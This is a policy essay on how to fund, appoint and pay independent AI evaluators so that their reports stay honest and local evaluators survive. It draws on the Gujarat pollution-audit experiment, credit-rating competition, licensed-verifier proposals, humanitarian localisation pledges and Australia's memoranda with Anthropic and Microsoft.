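The best evidence that changing how auditors are appointed and paid can make their reports more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

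Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factories in the study hired private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and waste water, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (about $480 at the time), while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 to conduct at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

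The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
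4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's figures matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, they reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Most of their figures were just below the limit, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

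Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants with the new rules than at the plants that paid them directly. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very high readings at plants in the old system increase the estimated effect. Capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings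 were genuine.

The experiment tested the four parts as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately.

The parts probably also depend on each other. Random assignment made $r_L$ and $r_S$ equal, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. Back-checks raised $q$, and higher pay and bonuses raised $D$ by giving an auditor more to lose. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings or accepted a bribe from the plant.

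Gujarat's regulator later changed its rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports that guidelines issued in 2015 require random assignment of auditors. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the revised scheme cited it.

### Applying the experiment to AI

Back-checks would be fairly easy to arrange for some AI tests. A chatbot test with 1,398 answers in Kiswahili would need a second group of speakers to regrade about 280 of them. This would catch careless or biased grading, but it wouldn't show whether the evaluator had asked the right questions. A bonus for agreeing with the second group could discourage an evaluator from reporting a harm that others had overlooked.

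Local evaluators could also do the back-checks. If a large firm in London tested a model in ten languages, an organisation in Dakar could re-grade a fifth of the Wolof answers. The work would be cheap, need little security and give the organisation influence over the result. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks were not allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they had no reason to please them.

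Random assignment requires a reasonable number of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only two organisations can test a model in Wolof, a developer can stay on good terms with both and won't care which one it is assigned.

The effect of an honest report also depends on the regulator's power. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Few governments outside the main AI hubs could put similar pressure on a frontier developer. An honest report might therefore change the developer's behaviour less, although a local bank or ministry could still use it to choose a safer model.

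### Competition among credit raters

The history of credit ratings suggests that supporting new evaluators may not help if the existing ones are too lenient.

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for it, and investors read it for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the American market until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied between industries, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare industries where competition increased a lot with those where it increased less.

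Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share, and that these ratings became a poorer guide to bond prices and defaults. In one estimate, in industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer. The ratio was only 2.2 where Fitch's share was high. The results held when they predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share, which later events could not have influenced.

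Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Accurate ratings are expensive to produce, and they earn an agency future business. That business is worth less if a third agency takes part of it, so $D$ falls in the inequality above. They think it less likely that borrowers shopped around for the best grade, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid.

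Other studies found different results. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's ratings of government debt were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, gained share.

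Becker and Milbourn also mention markets where competition seems to have helped, including stock analysis. Stock analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their advice, not from the companies they analyse. They also make short-term predictions, so investors find out sooner who was wrong.

The evidence is too mixed to show that competition usually makes ratings worse, but it gives little reason to expect competition to improve scrutiny when the evaluated company pays. If five organisations can test a model in Hausa and the developer picks one, the four strictest may never get the job. Terms that keep all five in business preserve local capacity, but the developer can still avoid the evaluators it likes least. Having several organisations is much more useful when somebody else chooses the evaluator, because random assignment, rotation and back-checks all need more than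 one qualified candidate.

### The argument over licensed verifiers

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on competition between private evaluators. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a "regulatory market", in which a government sets an outcome, such as a level of safety, and private organisations compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out a similar idea in 2023. Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a version with licensed "independent verification organisations". A developer that volunteered for verification would gain some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to achieve the government's safety outcomes could lose its licence.

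The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that such verifiers would compete on speed and cost, and offer only the minimum safety the government demands. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if one agency refused the top grade, the bank went to another. The agencies had government approval, as the verifiers would. Penalties for bad ratings took about a decade and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

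Customers might not demand strict verifiers either. Scholl contrasts AI with buildings, whose buyers want good fire safety because they would suffer from a fire. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product because they would not bear all the harm it could cause.

The study of corporate bonds isn't direct evidence for Scholl's example, since Becker and Milbourn left out bundled loans. They do explain why shopping for a grade was easier with bundled loans. An agency could rate an ordinary company from public accounts, but it needed the bank's private information to rate a bundle. An unreleased AI model resembles a bundle because nobody can test it without the developer's help. A released model is closer to an ordinary bond because a local evaluator can test it without an invitation and publish a result that contradicts the developer's chosen verifier. Scholl's objection is therefore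 strongest for tests before release.

Supporters of licensed verifiers have offered several answers to the worry about weak oversight. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that verifiers could establish the facts separately from political decisions about what to make companies do. Scholl doubts that facts can be insulated from politics, citing vaccines as a safe product caught up in it. Hadfield and Clark would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties without dropping the client. That would help, because a verifier whose only penalty is dropping a developer loses income by imposing it. But neither idea stops the developer from choosing a lenient verifier at the start.

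Assigning verifiers at random would stop this. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers invent better tests. The Gujarat bonuses partly answer this objection, since they gave randomly assigned auditors a reason to be accurate. But auditors earned the bonuses by matching a standard measurement, so they would have gained nothing by inventing a new one.

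Kalkar and colleagues accept the comparison with credit agencies but still propose using licensed verifiers. In their design, verifiers compete for approval from an independent fund that considers reviews of their past work. A separate budget pays for new methods. This seems the best available answer to Scholl, although nobody has tried it in AI. Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could benefit from a larger market.

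### Where the money and the choice would go

The following table compares arrangements already in use or in law with three proposals.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce's own funders, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | It must have an audit but can pick the auditor |
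| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers, with some help from philanthropists | The fund | It can stop contributing |
| Government grants | Taxpayers | A government agency | It can refuse special access unless a law requires it |
| Licensed verifiers with a levy | Developers, and later other companies that use AI | The fund | Only with evidence of a conflict of interest or missing qualifications |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest a voluntary pooled fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first contributors and provide the initial money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund,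 decide which evaluators qualify, and select and pay one for each assessment. Evaluators would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

Most local evaluators would struggle to qualify, because Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have strong internal security and a demonstrated record of attacking models to find weaknesses. They also focus on severe systemic risks and threats to national security, so a test for small frauds in Twi would be an unlikely choice. The fund could change this by reserving 5% of one $10 million contribution for evaluators outside the main hubs. That $500,000 would be enough to run the eight-person evaluator in the earlier Nairobi example for a year.

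The main weakness of a voluntary fund is that a developer can leave after a harsh report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is partly protected against this. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for the board, to last six years, and could not take it back. But the board still depends on Meta to add more. An evaluation fund that collected several years of contributions in advance would also depend on developers for more money, but it would have time to look for other sources if one left.

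**Government grants and brokering.** *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop evaluations: a government can do it alone, work with contractors, give grants to outside organisations or leave it to the AI company. The paper proposes nine criteria for deciding who is capable and suitable, and recommends public tools, accreditation and a service that connects evaluators with AI companies.

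Under a grant, a government agency picks the evaluator and pays it with taxpayers' money. The agency or another broker then introduces the evaluator to a developer. The developer no longer controls the evaluator's income, but it can decline the introduction unless the law requires it to accept. Declining matters little for a public chatbot, which the evaluator can test anyway, but it can prevent the evaluator from testing an unreleased model.

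A small local organisation is most likely to get this work if its own government pays for it. Kenya has more reason than California or Britain to fund a Kiswahili fraud test, and its officials could more easily find people able to write one. Government funding works less well when the evaluator is examining the government itself. Several Latin American evaluators examine welfare and prediction systems that public bodies use, and a ministry that funds them could reward leniency just as a company can. In those cases, a national research council or a foreign donor would be a safer funder.

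**Licensed verifiers with a levy.** Kalkar and colleagues describe the money's route in the most detail:

1. A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses verifiers, collects the fees.
3. Licensed verifiers bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
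4. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules first checks whether each plan is good enough, then compares prices among those that pass.
5. If several verifiers qualify, the fund rotates the work or selects competitively, without favouring those that have had it before.
6. The fund pays when the verifier completes agreed stages, whatever it finds.

Compulsory fees have precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors. Those fees support a regulator, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would use compulsory fees to pay private evaluators, who would still want more work from the fund.

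This design is the most favourable to small organisations. A verifier could get a licence for one kind of work, with paperwork suited to its size. Several verifiers could bid together, or a specialist could work under a larger firm. The committee would consider a verifier's experience with the people an AI system affects, and part of the fund would go to new entrants and training. A two-person team in Kampala could plausibly get a licence to test health chatbots in Luganda without proving it can investigate cyberattacks.

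The main obstacle is that the recent laws and proposals for licensed verifiers that Kalkar and colleagues list are all American. Connecticut's pilot will approve at most five verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months, but only for catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus and want verifiers to examine everyday uses too.

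They also argue that a finding about one group of users or one jurisdiction should not automatically apply to another. If so, an American certificate would be weak evidence of how the same model performs in a Kenyan clinic, and someone in Kenya would still have to require and pay for a separate test. A Kenyan levy would be easier to collect from local companies that use AI than from developers in California. If 50 banks, insurers and telephone companies each paid $5,000 a year, the levy would raise $250,000, enough to pay five evaluators $50,000 each. The fund could commission tests of the public models those companies rely on without the developer's consent.

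### Sharing the work without starving small evaluators

Gujarat's method of assignment may suit small evaluators better than bidding. The researchers gave each interested audit firm a number of plants in proportion to its certified teams, so small firms could get work without writing better proposals than large firms. An AI fund could divide work the same way among all evaluators that met a basic standard for a particular language and type of test. The fund would be less able to reward the best proposals, but back-checks and accuracy bonuses could make up part of that loss.

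Rotating a contract among evaluators is riskier. Suppose three local evaluators take yearly turns at one contract worth $95,000 a year. If staying eligible costs $70,000 a year, as in the earlier example, each spends $210,000 over three years to earn $95,000. Even if fixed costs were $10,000 a year, an evaluator would need other income to keep its staff during the two years without the contract.

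The fund could instead rotate the companies. One evaluator might test OpenAI's models this year, Anthropic's next year and Google's the year after, while the other two follow the same sequence from different starting points. All three evaluators would have work every year, and none would stay with one developer long enough to depend on its goodwill. This would cost $285,000 because it would require three contracts a year instead of one.

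A fund that supplied most of a local evaluator's income could force it to close by changing priorities, much as a developer could. Contracts lasting two or three years, with at least six months' notice before they end, would reduce that risk. The fund should also give written reasons when it drops an evaluator and allow an appeal to someone outside the fund, because its managers may have their own reasons to avoid an evaluator that causes trouble.

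## Pledges and government agreements that set terms for large partners

Most countries outside the main AI hubs have no law that creates an independent fund or makes a developer accept an evaluator it didn't choose. Local evaluators in those countries have to negotiate their own terms, usually with a company that needs the partnership much less than they do.

Suppose the evaluator charges $P$, and the developer could get equally good work elsewhere at a total cost of $A$. The most that better terms can cost the developer before it goes elsewhere is

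$$A - P$$

In the earlier invented example, a large evaluator in San Francisco cost $97,000 and a local one with two contracts cost $95,000. The local evaluator could therefore ask for terms worth up to $2,000, barely enough to pay a lawyer to draft them. If the San Francisco firm had to spend another $40,000 finding and supervising Hausa speakers, the local evaluator could ask for up to $42,000, enough for a fair share of rent and some training. Even then, it would probably settle for less if losing the contract meant dismissing two people.

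### What a local evaluator can hold back

An evaluator can raise $A$ by having something the developer can't easily get from anyone else. Language expertise is one example, but a developer can hire the few people who have it. Data gives the evaluator a longer-lasting advantage if it doesn't hand the data over. For example, a set of unpublished fraud scenarios in Hausa stays valuable for years if the evaluator runs the tests itself, but is worth much less once the developer has a copy.

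A Kenyan bank or ministry may trust a result from a local evaluator it has known for years more than the same result from a stranger. A developer can't acquire that trust by hiring one of the evaluator's engineers. But the evaluator could lose it by appearing to work for the developer, so it has a commercial reason to insist on its right to publish.

There seems to be no study of how well such pledges and agreements work for AI evaluators. In humanitarian aid, foreign agencies sometimes rely on local organisations because the agencies can't reach the people who need help. *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026) mentions this as one possible reason for funding local groups, and warns that the money doesn't necessarily come on good terms.

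Where local evaluators lack this kind of leverage, someone else has to set the terms, such as a group of funders, a research body or a government.

### The Grand Bargain

The best-documented attempt is the Grand Bargain, a 2016 agreement in which large donors, UN agencies and charities committed to a target of at least 25% of humanitarian funding going "as directly as possible" to local and national organisations by 2020. The *Definitions Paper* (2018) from the IASC, a committee that coordinates humanitarian agencies, defines this as a global target for all the funding combined, so no single donor had to reach 25%.

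The signatories disagreed about what they had promised. Devex reported that at their first annual meeting, NEAR, a network of local organisations, insisted that the money should go straight from donor to local group. Others wanted to count money that passed through a UN agency or an international charity. In 2023 a smaller group of signatories, with NEAR as a co-chair, agreed on a definition, set out in the Grand Bargain's *Caucus on funding for localisation*. Money counts if it passes through no more than one intermediary. The local branch of an international charity doesn't count as local unless it raises its own funds and governs itself. An agency also can't count goods or cash it hands out itself, or the salaries of its own partnership staff. National governments count as local, and they received over a third of the money from 2022 to 2024.

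Pearson and Rieger combined several public databases to estimate the share of humanitarian funding that reached local and national organisations:

| Share of funding | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the donor | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Direct and indirect, without the newer UN data | 3.2% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
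| Direct and indirect, with the newer UN data | – | – | – | 6.7% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

The total for 2024 was about $3.6 billion. No country with a UN-coordinated response plan reached 25% over 2022–2024. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because international charities publish little about the money they pass on.

Estimates of the share for 2022 were 2.3%, 3.5% and 6.7%, depending on which payments researchers included and could find.

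Direct funding has risen since 2019, but the Grand Bargain pledge accounts for little of the increase. From 2022 to 2024, the governments that had signed it together gave local organisations about $0.5 billion directly. Saudi Arabia, which had not signed, gave $1.9 billion, mostly to other governments. In 2025 it provided over 60% of all direct funding.

### Why the target failed

In 2022, 13 of the 66 signatories reported reaching the 25% target, according to Green (2023), in *Why the 'Grand Bargain' failed to deliver its promise of local funding*. According to a summary on ReliefWeb, 15 aid organisations claimed to have reached it in another round of reports, though some did not follow the agreed definition closely. One of them, the World Food Programme, reported a figure for 2024 that was almost seven times what Pearson and Rieger could find in its public data. The figure probably included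 the value of food and cash that local partners handed out, and the programme had never endorsed the 2023 rules.

Green's interviewees gave several other explanations. In an emergency, donors send large sums quickly to agencies that can handle them. Most donors have no links with local organisations and too few staff to manage hundreds of small grants. Reporting to a public database was not compulsory. Many local groups had never heard of the target, so they couldn't hold anyone to it.

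A large AI developer has some of the same habits. One contract with Accenture is much less work for the developer's lawyers than ten contracts in ten countries, even if the ten would cost less.

A target for the amount of money can also leave out the terms attached to it. Pearson and Rieger found that the median grant to refugee-led organisations lasted 24 months when it came directly from a government or foundation, 12 months through most intermediaries and 7 months through an international charity. The sample was incomplete and the donors may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that an evaluator working as a subcontractor could also get shorter grants. In *Protecting Progress on Localization*, a post by the account lorev on Oxfam America's blog, the charity argues that localisation could become little more than subcontracting of projects that outsiders designed. It still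 credits the target with keeping some pressure on donors, and a few signatories did change how they fund. NEAR's *Under pressure* (2025) is more critical and calls an arrangement steered mainly by international organisations ineffective and no longer legitimate.

Voluntary pledges can also disappear when a funder's leadership changes. USAID had separately promised to send a quarter of its money through local organisations. After the second Trump administration's cuts, direct American humanitarian funding to these organisations fell from about $50 million a year to $5.4 million in 2025.

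Private foundations have been even less open about their progress. More than two dozen of them pledged to give priority to local leadership. Two years later only one had published data on what it had done, according to Devex's *Have foundations met their local funding commitments?*

### Where the share did rise

The pooled funds that OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, runs for individual countries did much better. Donors pay in without choosing projects, and people in the country decide who gets the money. Local organisations received 18% of it directly in 2016 and 46% in 2025. The 2025 share was 55% when money passed on by the first recipients is included.

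These funds differ from the Grand Bargain as a whole in several ways. A single office manages them and can change its own rules, whereas no one could order the Grand Bargain's 66 signatories to act. The office publishes each grant almost as soon as it is made, so outsiders can check its claims. In 2024 its total differed from Pearson and Rieger's by about 1%. Local organisations that pass the fund's checks may also find it easier to get money from other funders.

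The share rose partly because the funds' budgets fell. But the amount that went directly to local organisations also rose, from $132 million in 2016 to $426 million in 2025. The share varied widely between countries. Six of the 20 funds active in 2025 gave local organisations over 70%, while others gave them less than 5%. In nearly every country, a few recipients got most of the money.

The United States has pledged another $2 billion to OCHA's funds. To keep the local share at 46%, the funds would have to give about $920 million of it to local organisations, more than twice what they gave them directly in 2025. Pearson and Rieger doubt that the funds can grow this fast while becoming more local. A target for AI evaluation could run into the same difficulty much sooner. If only three people can test a model in Wolof, a promise to triple spending on Wolof tests will mostly raise their pay,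 unless some of the money goes to training more people.

### Codes for research partnerships

Universities have written codes that cover the terms of a partnership as well as its funding. The TRUST Code, developed by an EU-funded project and published in 2018, has 23 articles on research in poorer places, grouped under fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under the code, partners should decide together whether a study is locally relevant. They should include local researchers "wherever possible" in study design, data ownership and authorship, and pay translators, interpreters and local coordinators fairly.

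The Cape Town Statement, which grew out of a 2022 conference on research integrity, makes 20 recommendations. It treats unfair partnerships as a failure of research integrity and calls on funders, universities and journals to share responsibility for preventing them. The Africa Charter for Transformative Research Collaborations, launched by African university bodies and their partners in 2023, is the most ambitious of the three. It calls for changes in who sets research questions, whose theories and languages count, and who controls budgets and data.

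Nobody seems to have published a count of how many partnerships comply with any of these codes. The TRUST Code has the strongest backing because the European Commission refers research grant applicants to it. Some journals, including PLOS journals, also ask authors who worked abroad to describe how they involved local people. These checks are useful, but they rely on researchers' accounts of their own conduct.

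The Barcelona ultrasound study had ten co-authors from African institutions, but none had a recorded role in design or analysis. A journal that only counted names would probably still have approved of it. An evaluator that wants to use one of these codes should therefore turn the code's general principles into specific clauses. For example, "local researchers take part in design" could become "the local evaluator writes and signs off the scoring rules for fraud before testing starts".

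### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

A government can offer a developer more than a small evaluator can, including land, electricity, customers and public approval. On 1 April 2026 Australia became one of the first countries to use this bargaining power in a general agreement with a frontier developer. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of the agreement, a memorandum with Anthropic.

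The memorandum provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand new capabilities and risks. It doesn't specify how often they will happen, which models they will cover or whether the institute will test anything. Anthropic will also "explore opportunities" to work with Australian universities, including on safety research, and intends to take steps towards giving local companies and researchers access to its infrastructure.

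The memorandum is a statement of intent without legal effect, and it does not commit either side to a later agreement. The Australian Government describes such arrangements as a way to "set expectations".

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to share its findings on new capabilities and risks, and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum doesn't mention joint evaluations, so if none took place, Australia could complain about a broken public promise but could not point to a clause requiring them.

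The same announcement included AUD 3 million in API credits, which are also absent from the memorandum. Four institutions received them:

- The Australian National University will study genetic data on rare diseases and use Claude in computing courses.
- The Garvan Institute of Medical Research will work on genomics, including the diagnosis of children with rare conditions.
- Murdoch Children's Research Institute will look for treatments for childhood heart disease.
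- The Curtin Institute for Data Science will use Claude in research projects in several fields.

These may be excellent uses of the credits, but none is an AI safety evaluation, so an Australian evaluator gains nothing directly from them.

The memorandum also has no terms on hiring. This could matter soon, because Anthropic announced a Sydney office in March and the AI Safety Institute was still "being established" on 25 May, according to the Australian Government's (2026) summary of a separate agreement with Britain. Both may have been recruiting from the same small group of people. The memorandum also doesn't cover notice periods, training places, funding for independent evaluators, the length of model access or the right to publish.

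### What Australia bargained for

Investment appears to have been the government's main aim. The Australian Government's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing note for ministers released under freedom-of-information rules, lists encouraging Anthropic's investment and operations first among Australia's aims, followed by signing the memorandum and then managing AI's effects on the economy and society. An agenda for a technical meeting, released with the note, allows 15 minutes for Anthropic's approach to model safety, testing and monitoring. Officials redacted much of the material, so they may have asked for more on safety than the visible parts suggest.

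In the memorandum's clearest promise to Australia, Anthropic commits to align its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for companies that build data centres. The government released these expectations on 23 March, nine days before the signing, and emails from that month show officials arranging to discuss how the memorandum could recognise them. According to the briefing note, Anthropic was attracted by Australia's potential for cheap renewable energy. The government therefore had a written standard and something the company wanted.

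It had no similar standard for evaluation partnerships. If it had published one that covered access, publication and hiring, officials could have asked Anthropic to accept the standard in a single sentence. The promise would still have had no legal force, but journalists and evaluators could have checked the company's actions against it.

The briefing note describes the memorandum as a "head agreement" that more detailed deals might follow, for instance on AI safety. Such terms would belong in those later deals, provided that the government publishes them. In a report by the news agency AAP, carried by the Shepparton News, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said that an agreement with one company was not enough. He also urged the government to provide real funding instead of relying on a non-binding memorandum.

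### Agreements with Microsoft and the American institute

Three weeks later, Australia signed a similar memorandum with Microsoft, also published by the Australian Government (2026).

| Subject | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Technical exchanges and collaborations on capabilities, opportunities and risks | Technical exchanges and joint research, including on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities |
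| Named safety topics | None | Overreliance on AI, emotional dependency and the behaviour of people who use companion chatbots |
| Universities and researchers | Possible joint research, and steps towards access to infrastructure | Possible support for AI research |
| Access to unreleased models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Right to publish results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hiring from local organisations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
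| Legal effect | None | None |

Microsoft's version is more useful to the institute because it names subjects the two could start working on. After a year, an official could check whether any research on companion chatbots had happened. But it omits the same protections for local capacity that Anthropic's does.

The United States obtained a more specific promise in 2024, when its AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Anthropic says its arrangement with Australia mirrors those it has with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and that early access has helped governments form an independent view of AI. Australia's memorandum contains no promise of early access, so the comparison will be accurate only if a later agreement adds one.

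Most countries have less to bargain with than Australia, which has a rich economy and ample land and sunlight. A developer might refuse a Kenyan official who asks for early access to a model. Several governments in a region could improve their chances by publishing the same standard for partnerships, so that a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its office to a neighboring country.

### The White House Accord

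Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

The accord may increase demand for outside evaluators, but a company could keep its promise by hiring a single American firm. A local evaluator would benefit only if the company or the overseer decided to extend the outside checks to other languages and countries.

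### Writing a pledge that outsiders can check

The Grand Bargain failed even though its numerical target was easy to understand. A target also seems to need an organisation responsible for meeting it and data that outsiders can check, and OCHA's funds have both. This conclusion is tentative, because nobody randomly assigned pledges to donors, and the people who run OCHA's funds may have cared more about local organisations.

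A funder's condition ought to be even stronger, because a recipient that ignores it loses money. But these pledges provide little evidence of this, since funders have rarely imposed such a condition. Pearson and Rieger found that donors often seemed unable or unwilling to make UN agencies report where their money went. They want donors to require this reporting collectively, through the agencies' governing bodies. The conditions Eticas proposes for anyone who funds an AI system would work similarly.

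The simplest measurable pledge for AI developers would be to spend a set share of their outside evaluation budget on local evaluators. The definition of local spending would matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on outside evaluation, including credits. It pays a London firm $1 million to test a model in African languages, and the firm passes $300,000 of this to an evaluator in Nairobi. The developer also gives African universities $500,000 in credits and pays an evaluator in Dakar $200,000 directly.

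| Payment | Generous count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| London firm's contract | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Credits | $500,000 | $0 |
| Contract in Dakar | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,700,000 | $500,000 |
| Share of $10 million | 17% | 5% |

The strict count follows the Grand Bargain's 2023 rules, which allow one intermediary and exclude what an international organisation spends on its own work. It goes slightly further than those rules by also excluding credits, because evaluators cannot spend them on salaries. A developer that used the generous count could announce 17% while local evaluators received 5%.

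Every year, the company should publish each recipient's name and the amount and length of its contract. A local evaluator could then check its entry against its own accounts. Publishing the length would show whether the company had met its spending target with dozens of two-month contracts. The company should also report how many people it hired from local evaluators that year, without naming them, because it could meet the target and still hire half of its partners' staff.

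A government could ask for the same figures when a developer applies to build a data centre or bids for a public contract. Australia's two memorandums rule out special treatment for the company in government procurement, but a reporting rule for every bidder would give nobody an advantage. A country without data centres to approve could still put the rule in its contracts for chatbots and other AI services, though it would have to ask before signing, while the company still wanted the business.
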